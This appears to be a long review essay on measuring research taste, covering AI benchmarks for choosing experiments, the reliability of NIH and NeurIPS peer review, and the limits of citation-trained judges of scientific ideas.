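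A further experiment could help separate the two explanations. Graders could compare Snyder's questions with trivial ones about the same subject, mixed in among the harder pairs. If they agreed on these easier pairs, they would share at least some standard for the models to learn, even if it could not settle close comparisons. If they disagreed even on the easier pairs, it would make little sense to say that the models had failed to learn good taste in questions.

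SnyderBench also provides some evidence on Nanda's belief that someone who is good at one part of taste tends to be good at the others. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that tactical and strategic taste can differ in quality, at least in AI models. But the scores for questions are noisy because the graders disagreed, and this noise may exaggerate the difference.

### Taste as a multiplier on experiments

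Forecasters of AI progress care about taste because computing time limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. If AI agents write code fast enough to keep the processors always busy, more agents writing code will not speed up the research, but choosing experiments that are twice as informative will help about as much as running twice as many. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) makes this argument and quotes the forecast *AI 2027* as warning of "sharply diminishing returns" unless the selection of experiments improves.

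In TasteVal, a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same processor. Running two processors at once would not be equivalent, because the researcher could not use the results from one to decide what to try on the other.

In the AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, taste has a large effect on how fast AI improves once it has fully automated coding. Better AI systems choose better experiments, which help produce still better systems. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling in research speed can arrive sooner than the last, even without other improvements.

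When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of how fast taste is improving into the model, the share of simulations with such an acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on TasteVal's small tasks, and that the ability to choose problems improves as quickly as the ability to design experiments. SnyderBench gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

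They also applied their estimate to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. The estimate implied that AI research could sustain its own acceleration under most of that model's assumptions if AI directed every experiment and none of the research budget went to people. If a third of the budget still went to human researchers, the acceleration would be self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

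The AI Futures Model also needs an estimate of how much taste varies among people, because it measures AI's progress against the human range. It assumes that a researcher three standard deviations above the median has about 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55. At that rate, someone nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, although the model includes limits that slow the growth at very high levels.

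The evidence for this pattern is thin. In a survey of 12 people, taste seemed to grow by about the same factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. That fits the assumption within the human range, but the survey recorded opinions and didn't cover taste beyond that range. The model also averages taste across a laboratory, which could undervalue the best researchers, because one person with excellent judgement may choose the direction for hundreds of others.

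Experiments like TasteVal could replace some of these opinions with measurements. If taste is log-normally distributed and each standard deviation multiplies it by 1.55, two researchers chosen at random should differ by a factor of at least 1.5 about half the time. To test this, several experts would need to attempt the same tasks more than once, to separate lasting differences in how much computing time they need from luck.

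## Do experts agree about good projects, and are they right?

Funders and conferences ask experts to judge projects because nobody can run every project that competes for a grant and compare the results, as Kanke did with 45-minute experiments. How far to trust the experts depends on whether they agree with one another and whether the projects they prefer turn out better. Agreement is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing how the projects turned out.

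### How far reviewers agree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually has about three scientists score a grant application before a panel discusses it. Pier, Brauer and colleagues re-created this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They found no agreement between reviewers of the same application, either in their scores or their written critiques. The estimated correlation between two reviewers' scores was zero, with a 95 per cent interval reaching 0.14.

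University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* reports that each reviewer turned strengths and weaknesses into a score consistently, but that reviewers differed in how they did it. Two people can notice the same flaw and disagree about how much it matters, and more technical knowledge would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers had few really bad ones to agree about. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications that included weak ones, two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.34. Suppose that this figure reflects real differences in quality, and that a funder picks out the best 18 per cent without error, which is roughly the range that Pier and colleagues' applications came from. The variance in quality among the winners is then only about 21 per cent of what it was among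 all applicants, while the reviewers' errors are as large as before. The correlation falls to

(0.34 × 0.21) ÷ (0.34 × 0.21 + 0.66) ≈ 0.10

which lies within Pier and colleagues' interval. Reviewers may therefore be fairly good at telling weak applications from strong ones and still disagree about which of the strong ones are best.

Discussion can bring reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement without making separate panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement among individual reviewers in mock panels was 0.08 before discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

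The NeurIPS committees did better than this. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the 2021 conference in which two committees judged the same 882 papers. The reviewers weren't told about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0 per cent), compared with the 35.1 per cent expected if they had accepted the same share of papers at random. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a smaller experiment in 2014, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9 per cent), compared with 37.5 per cent for random choice.

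The people making recommendations had marked some of the disputed papers as borderline, at the organisers' request. If we count these near misses as agreement, the 2021 figure drops to 16.0 per cent. The two sets of committees agreed much less about which papers were the very best. They chose 29 and 25 papers to highlight at the conference, and only three papers were on both lists.

Some funders report much closer agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals to a large European Union programme, each with three raters. For the median proposal, the raters' scores deviated by an average of only 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But close scores don't show that the raters ranked the proposals in the same order. If most proposals score between 80 and 95, raters can differ by only a few points and still rank them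 quite differently.

Choosing reviewers more carefully may not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders to see whether disagreement was related to factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Most of the effects were small.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

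Disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. In the simplest model, each score is the project's true quality plus an error. The errors are equally large on average for all reviewers, and are unrelated to the project's quality and to one another. The correlation between two reviewers, r, is then also the reliability of one reviewer's score, and

reliability of the average of k reviewers = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

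highest possible correlation with true quality = √reliability

If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, one reviewer's score can correlate with true quality at no more than √0.3, or about 0.55. Averaging four reviewers' scores raises the reliability to 1.2 ÷ 1.9, or 0.63, and the maximum correlation with true quality to about 0.79.

In practice, reviewers often make the same mistakes. They may all favour fashionable topics, and the model would then count that preference as insight. The last column below shows the correlation with true quality if half of the variation that reviewers share comes from fashion and is unrelated to quality.

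| Number of reviewers | Reliability of their average | Ceiling if errors are independent | Correlation with quality if half of what they share is fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Adding reviewers averages out their individual quirks but not the fashion.

Reviewers' errors can also cancel out when their scores are averaged. Suppose a project's quality is half rigour and half importance, and the two vary independently. If a statistician scores the rigour accurately and a doctor scores the importance accurately, their scores will not correlate, but the average will match the project's quality exactly. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for Hesselberg and colleagues' study, describes some disagreement as desirable because no reviewer can know a whole field. Low agreement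 is worrying mainly when reviewers are supposed to be judging the same thing.

A correlation of 0.3 between two reviewers is realistic. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, and most papers had at least three reviewers on each committee. Applying the formula for three reviewers in reverse gives a correlation of about 0.3 between individual reviewers.

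Cortes and Lawrence got a higher figure by modelling about 6,000 individual scores from 2014. After they corrected for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share, which implies a correlation of 0.5 between individual reviewers. They thought this fitted the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But if individual scores correlated at 0.5, the averages of three reviewers should have correlated at about 0.75. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, as they did on the NIH mock panels. In 2021, discussion barely brought the committees closer together. The correlation between them was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards.

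The ceiling can be much lower for grant proposals. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists each review three of 48 NIH proposals. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, which puts the ceiling at about 0.45, and that a reliability of 0.5 would require 12 reviewers. All 48 proposals were eventually funded, some after revision, so agreement would probably have been higher across the full range of proposals.

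In Forscher and colleagues' study, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. They may have been counting publications and previous grants, which would give different reviewers similar results. Forscher and colleagues point out that this would make the scores reliable but not necessarily valid.

### Do better grant scores lead to better research?

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported in *Science* that NIH reviewers can predict success to some extent. They analysed 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, each with a percentile score (0 is best). Among grants that the same committee considered in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 19.6 per cent fewer citations.

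Reviewers could have achieved this just by favouring applicants with successful records, whose next projects would probably succeed too. When Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publications, qualifications, previous grants and institutions, the difference shrank to 14.8 per cent. So the reviewers seem to have noticed something in the proposals that was not obvious from the applicants' records.

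The scores best predicted exceptional success. With the same adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 per cent. Li and Agha found no evidence that reviewers could screen out projects that would produce little-cited papers.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Among these grants, scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54 per cent of the time. Seventeen per cent of the 1,987 grants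 with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations.

These findings do not contradict each other. The grants in Li and Agha's sample received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. With that much variation, a 15 per cent difference between averages is a poor guide to how any one project will turn out, but it could still be worth a lot to a funder that supports thousands of them.

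By looking only at the top 20 per cent of applications, Fang and colleagues also made the scores look less informative than they would be across all applications. Their result amounts to a correlation of about 0.09 within that group. If scores and citations were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.19 among all applications would produce this. That is still modest, and it is only a guess about the full range, because Li and Agha's sample also consisted entirely of funded projects and nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

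Correcting properly for this truncation is hard. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, warn that the few projects funded despite worse scores are not typical of projects with those scores. Li and Agha saw signs of this among the 1 per cent of grants with scores worse than 50, where worse scores went with more citations, perhaps because NIH staff had recognised good projects that reviewers had missed. NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix problems found in review, so the funded project may be better than the one the reviewers scored.

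*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers can identify the top 2 per cent of applications but cannot rank those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. Most NIH decisions fall in that range, since the funding cutoff is usually between the 10th and 20th percentiles. Fang and colleagues therefore proposed that reviewers identify the top 20 per cent and that NIH choose among these by lottery or according to its priorities. Their analysis is more relevant than Li and Agha's to a funder choosing between applications at the 5th and 15th percentiles, though Li and Agha's is better evidence that expert judgement adds information beyond an applicant's record.

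### Conference scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers submitted to it. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which could easily be chance. They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers online or in other publications, and among these the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at recognizing which ones were good.

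Truncation could also explain part of this difference. Nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, so their scores varied less than those of the rejected papers. If scores and citations had a correlation of 0.25 across all submissions, we would expect a correlation of about 0.13 among the top-scoring quarter and 0.19 among the rest. Both figures are within the margin of error of what Cortes and Lawrence found. The reviewers' scores may therefore have weakly predicted citations for both good and bad papers.

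Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations. If so, the reviewers were responding to how well the researchers had presented the work rather than to whether they had chosen a good problem.

### Judging an idea before anyone tries it

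Conference reviewers can see a project's results, but researchers have to choose projects without them. Si and colleagues had experts score 43 ideas from 1 to 10, had other researchers carry the ideas out, and then had different experts score them on the same scale. People came up with 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
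|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored significantly higher than the other ideas before the work began, but lower afterwards. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance. The larger fall in the model's scores is very unlikely to be due to chance.

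Reviewers' comments suggest why the first ratings were too generous. Many reviewers assumed that an idea would work when they rated it. One wrote that a proposal would be worthy of any conference "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers pointed out that a method hardly beat a simple alternative, used too much computing power or needed stronger comparisons. Nobody had raised most of these problems earlier.

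Some of the model's proposals were also impractical. Six called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Si and colleagues got the same overall findings when they left those six out.

The average scores for human ideas hardly changed except on the overall rating, but the experts may still have misjudged individual ideas, because overestimates of some can balance underestimates of others. That would fit the weak correlations between early and late scores. Among the model's ideas, the ones that most excited reviewers beforehand even tended to excite them less afterwards.

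Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed 25 researchers in language processing descriptions of pairs of methods, each pair from a published paper, without the results. They asked which method had done better on most of a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 63 per cent.

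The experts hardly agreed with each other either. On average, an expert sided with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people voting by coin toss would side with their own majority 69 per cent of the time on average.

Wen and colleagues also report that the best expert on each topic was right 60.0 per cent of the time. But they picked these experts using the same answers they scored them on, and each topic had only about nine pairs. If five people guessed nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest would average about 69 per cent right. The figure is therefore no evidence that some of the experts had a talent for this.

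Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult summaries of older papers. It then judged 29 of the experts' 45 pairs correctly (64.4 per cent), while the experts got 22 right. Across the full test set of 1,585 pairs, its accuracy rose from about 52 per cent before training to 77 per cent.

Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing, but they marked the models more strictly than the experts. The experts answered each question once, while a model was counted as wrong if it changed its answer when the order of the two methods was swapped. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25 per cent under this rule.

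The trained model may have learned something other than judgement. Papers usually report that the new method won, so a model could do well by recognising which method was the paper's own. To check for this, Wen and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where the older one did, and found it was similar. They acknowledged they could not rule out every such shortcut. On 33 comparisons from Si and colleagues' unpublished projects, the model was right 21 times, which is encouraging but could be luck.

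When Wen and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell back to 48 per cent and it lost its advantage. They think this was probably because the model wrote its own examples of reasoning for the training, and many of them were unsound. The result also looks a little like Polanyi's claim that experts know things they cannot put into words, but the first explanation is simpler. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on the same kind of comparison.

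Experts in other fields have made better forecasts. In a 2018 study, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work at a tedious typing task under 15 incentives. The average of all the forecasts was close to the results, and more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or a higher rank did no better. Non-experts made larger errors but ranked the incentives about as well.

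DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters had an easier job than Wen and colleagues' experts in at least one respect, because they first saw the results for three other incentives. Averaging forecasts helps only when people have some idea of the answer and make different mistakes. If each of Wen and colleagues' experts was just guessing, averaging 208 of their guesses would not have helped.

### Predicting a result and knowing whether it matters

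Someone who could predict the result of every experiment might still choose projects badly. Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two trials. The first tests a drug that will almost certainly work, but doctors already prescribe it and would continue to do so whatever the trial found. The second tests a cheap treatment that has a 20 per cent chance of replacing an operation for thousands of patients a year. A good forecaster could estimate both chances correctly and still not see that the second trial is the better choice, because that also depends on what people would do differently after each result.

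The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by DellaVigna and Pope tested only the ability to forecast. Nobody asked the experts whether the benchmarks were worth improving on or whether the effect of incentives on typing was worth studying. Citations, which Li and Agha used, depend on the ability to forecast, the ability to judge what is worth studying, and how well the researchers did the work.

Si and colleagues' excitement ratings also combine how likely an idea seems to work with how valuable it would be if it did. A reviewer who wrongly expected an idea to work might be less excited after seeing the results, but still think success would have been just as valuable. The fall in scores for the model's ideas therefore shows that reviewers were too optimistic about them, but not that they misjudged which problems matter.

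Experts seem to agree even less about importance than about overall quality. Forscher and colleagues estimated that it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to judge a proposal's significance with a reliability of 0.5, compared with 12 for its overall impact. At NeurIPS in 2014, the two committees' ratings of a paper's potential impact correlated at only 0.27, about half the correlation for their main scores. Some of that difference may be because reviewers could only choose between two levels of impact. SnyderBench's graders also disagreed about which political questions were more important.

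People who know the work well disagree too. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. When two people had written several papers together, they disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues. They would have disagreed half the time if they had ranked at random.

Si and colleagues could have separated the two abilities by asking their first reviewers to estimate the chance that each idea would work, and to say how valuable the project would be if it did and if it did not. The results would show whether the estimated chances were right. New reviewers who knew the outcome could then rate the value of the findings, which would at least show whether experts judge importance differently when they know the result.

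## Can later citations serve as the measure of good taste?

Citations seem to avoid the problem of disagreement among experts. Databases record when millions of papers were cited. *TASTE* relies on experienced researchers to say which proposals they prefer, but anyone can show an AI model two old papers, ask which one later received more citations, and check the answer immediately.

Some measures make citations part of the definition of taste. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores papers on seven qualities. Citations count for 29.5 per cent of the total and the journal's prestige for 15.3 per cent. Another 10.1 per cent depends on the number of authors and countries, so adding a co-author from another country can raise a paper's taste score. Gao and colleagues chose the weights according to how well each quality predicted citations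 and journal prestige in 998 quantum physics papers, then used the same weights for medicine and finance.

Citations are somewhat related to research quality. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared citations with expert scores for 87,739 articles from Britain's national research assessment. The correlation was positive in every field but ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and no field had a citation level above which every article was excellent. The true correlation may be stronger, because researchers submitted only a few papers each, presumably their best, and each assessor had to score about 370 papers in a year. But some panels could consult citation data when assessors disagreed, which would inflate the correlation.

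### Training a judge on pairs of papers

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They define a paper's impact as the citations it can be expected to receive over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t, and E means the expected value. Nobody can observe the whole sum, so in practice they use the citations that papers have received so far.

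The study paired papers from the same subfield and period, drawn from 2.1 million on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work. It kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own total. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but not 15. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

They then trained a language model, Scientific Judge, on these pairs. The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. It answers each question eight times. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored above the average of the eight.

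Finally, they used a version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to generate ideas. The Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposes eight follow-up projects. The judge compares each proposal with the other seven, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

The table shows how often the most accurate version of the judge picked the right paper. A pick counted only if it was right with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

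| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training papers | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Some of what the judge learned carried over to other fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent in physics and from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent in mathematics. Training on all fields raised those figures to 81.2 and 89.7 per cent. Much of the skill in physics was therefore specific to that field.

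The judge's accuracy also did not come from recalling the answers. Training still raised it from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent on 194 pairs of papers that appeared after the release of its base model. But GPT-5.4, which had no special training on these pairs, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test, 1.1 percentage points behind the judge. Either most of this skill comes with general ability, or GPT-5.4 had already learned from its training data which of the older papers had become famous.

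The test is easier than choosing a project. In the main test, the two papers differed by at least 32 citations and the more-cited paper had at least twice as many as the other, which excludes close calls. Abstracts also usually report results, so a judge may read that a method beat all its rivals, which its inventors could not have known when they chose to work on it.

The evidence that the Thinker has good ideas is weaker, because nobody carried them out. Three other language models compared its proposals with those of the same model before training, and picked the trained model's as likely to receive more citations 81.5 per cent of the time. But when Tong and colleagues trained the Thinker with a judge that was not trained on citations, the three models still picked its proposals 73.0 per cent of the time. Most of its advantage therefore did not depend on the citation data.

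### Predicting citations without the results

Mahajan and colleagues' TastyBench tries to remove the results from the question. They collected 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They ranked these by citation velocity,

V = dC/dt

where C is the total number of citations at time t. In practice, this is the slope of a straight line fitted to the citation counts, here over the first 15 months.

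Mahajan and colleagues used a language model to reduce each abstract to its technical idea, without the results. They had other models compare the ideas in pairs, then turned the choices into a ranking with Elo, the chess rating system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the true ranking, even when told to judge only by citation velocity. Longer summaries of the methods did not help much. When Gemini read the papers' full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one.

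This suggests that much of the apparent skill at predicting citations comes from knowing how the project turned out. But TastyBench was also harder because its papers were all on one subject and had all attracted some attention. With 38 papers, it would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested.

Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, found that leading language models and a version of Tong and colleagues' judge were unreliable at ranking papers in three fast-moving areas of AI. They measured impact by combining citations with online attention and the popularity of the papers' software. Their own method estimates the direction in which each topic is moving and gives high scores to papers that point the same way. It achieved a correlation of just over 0.5, equivalent to ordering about two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs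 correctly.

If that predicts impact better than an assessment of the paper itself, citations partly measure how well a paper fits the trend. There could be other explanations, since Ding and colleagues also trained the method on the impact of past papers. A paper's text alone also helps predict its citations. *MIRAI* (2026) describes an earlier model by Hirako and colleagues that predicted citations in computational linguistics from the text, with a correlation of 0.436.

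*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on forecasts of citations and other outcomes. The agents get a fixed set of evidence from before a cutoff date and have no internet access. They predict which of four papers from the same conference will receive the most citations, which award level a paper will reach, what a professor will work on next, and how well models will do on benchmarks. The paper calls the method "semi-verifiable" because the outcomes can be checked but are only imperfect signs of an idea's quality.

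Letting agents search and analyse the evidence raised their accuracy on citations by about ten percentage points but made little difference for awards. No agent predicted the award level correctly for more than about a third of the 2025 papers, while random guessing among the four levels would be right a quarter of the time. Some agents ran out of steps before answering, which lowered their scores. Awards may also be hard to predict, because the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on only three of the papers they highlighted.

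### Matching what researchers did next

Citations exist only for papers that somebody wrote, so they cannot directly score a new idea. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, gets round this by looking for later papers that resemble the idea. An AI system proposes ideas using literature from before June 2023, and a program searches 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for close matches. Each matching paper scores

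0.6 × citations (on a scale from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference

and the idea receives the score of its best match, or zero if it has none.

Ideas from a system that searched the literature had an average HindSight score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the same language model without search. Another language model rated the two sets almost equally. Among the ideas from the system with search, those the rater considered more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But any idea unlike anything in the later literature scores zero, so some truly novel ideas would also score zero.

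Citations also affect these scores less than the formula suggests. The median score for the system with search was 0.403, almost exactly what an idea gets for matching a little-cited paper at a leading conference. The language model's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. That could have raised both systems' scores, though it does not by itself explain the difference between them.

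*IdeaTaste* compares a set of AI-written research proposals with a set of human papers from 2026. AI agents searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. One score measures how closely the proposals' reference lists match the papers'. The other measures what share of the human papers' content appears in similar proposals, after each idea is split into its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution.

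The second score gives more weight to rarer matches. If a share p of human papers match another human paper on some part, a match on that part has a weight of −log₂ p. Among human papers on machine-learning systems, 42.6 per cent matched another on motivation and 4.0 per cent on approach, so a match on approach counts almost four times as much as one on motivation (4.6 against 1.2).

Human papers also don't often match each other, so *IdeaTaste* uses their rate of agreement as the human level. The agents reached about 26 per cent of that level on references and 18 per cent on ideas. The table shows the share of human papers in machine-learning systems that were matched on each part when the agents were assigned topics.

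| Part of the idea | By other human papers | By Llama 4 Scout | By DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

The AI models were much better at matching problems and motivations than approaches and plans. For example, one human paper addressed the delay in loading parts of a large model into memory by training the model to reuse recently used parts. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because approaches are more specific than problems and people match them less often too. The human match rate may also be too high a standard, since people writing in 2026 could respond to the same new developments, while the AI models knew only about developments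 up to 2025.

Closer matching probably does not mean better taste. Eleven reviewers rated a sample of the proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most human ideas, received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

The reviewers' judgments of individual proposals did give some support to matching. They thought proposals with no human counterpart were less likely to succeed, and *IdeaTaste* concludes that these proposals were weaker, not overlooked opportunities. But the two groups received almost the same overall ratings (37.9 and 39.2), and nobody tested whether the proposals would succeed. Reviewers may simply find familiar ideas more believable.

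Matching later papers can be a sign of foresight, because researchers often move towards a problem when they have good reason to think they can solve it, but it can also be a sign of conformity. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its score favours mainstream and incremental work. Even a correct forecast may be a poor guide to what to work on. If 50 groups are about to pursue an idea, one more group will probably add little, yet the idea will score well because so many papers will match it.

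A single standard for a whole community also hides differences between its members. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to predict which ideas individual researchers would prefer. A model trained on one doctoral researcher's ratings predicted that person's preferences correctly 80.0 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for a model trained on another researcher's ratings and 45.8 per cent for one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings. The two researchers' tastes overlapped considerably, but the AI's preferences did not help predict this researcher's.

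### What else brings citations

Famous authors attract citations whatever they work on, which is also a problem for the Q model. *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications* (2024) adds that authors can raise their own citation counts by citing themselves or joining groups that cite each other. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, adjusts citations for how widely cited the authors already were, and even then uses them only to support other evidence.

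Tong and colleagues withheld authors' names from their judge. They also tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter, and on another 245 pairs of papers with especially similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these two tests, so the judge had learned more than which authors, institutions or broad topics are popular.

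Fame can still affect the result. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly favours a paper on a training algorithm because such algorithms stay useful longer. But according to the paper's abstract, the algorithm also improved Qwen3, a well-known family of AI models. A similar algorithm from an unknown group might have received far fewer citations.

Useful tools attract citations too. Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein is one of the most cited in science because so many laboratories used the method. Inventing a method that thousands of people need may show excellent taste, but a judge trained on citations could learn to prefer methods to discoveries that matter just as much.

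Publishing first also helps a paper get cited. Comparing papers from the same month corrects for the extra time older papers have had to collect citations, but not for this advantage. A group that chose the same problem as a rival and finished three weeks later may be cited less, even if its judgement was equally good.

Abandoned projects receive no citations. Suppose one idea has a 10 per cent chance of working and would bring 200 citations, and another has an 80 per cent chance and would bring 40. The second is the better bet, with 32 expected citations against 20. But if only successful projects become papers, a judge trained on citations will learn that papers like the first receive five times as many. A model trained to score well with that judge will tend to propose ideas that would be impressive if they worked, giving too little weight to their chance of working.

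Some of these errors average out over thousands of papers, so citations are safer for comparing two AI models than for judging one project. The effects of fashion and fame do not average out, just as adding reviewers does not remove a fashion they share. The judge's success at predicting review scores is little reassurance, because reviewers may follow the same fashions as the people who cite the papers.

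### How citations would have judged Mendel

In 1866, Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas. Biologists took more than three decades to accept the work, and *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) notes that delayed recognition is sometimes called "Mendel syndrome".

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival botany paper from 1866 received five citations a year for ten years and then none, while Mendel's received three before 1900 and 20 a year starting in 1900. After two years, the rival would lead by about ten citations to none. That is enough for Tong and colleagues to include the pair under their rules and train the judge to prefer the rival. Mendel's total would not pass the rival's 50 until 1902.

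TastyBench would have excluded Mendel's paper because it had fewer than 20 citations. HindSight would have given a score near zero to an AI that proposed the same experiments in 1865, because the proposal's best match would have been a paper that hardly anyone cited. Tong and colleagues' definition of impact correctly credits Mendel's paper, because it counts citations with no time limit. But their test on papers from 2025 used citation counts from July 2026, when the papers were at most 19 months old.

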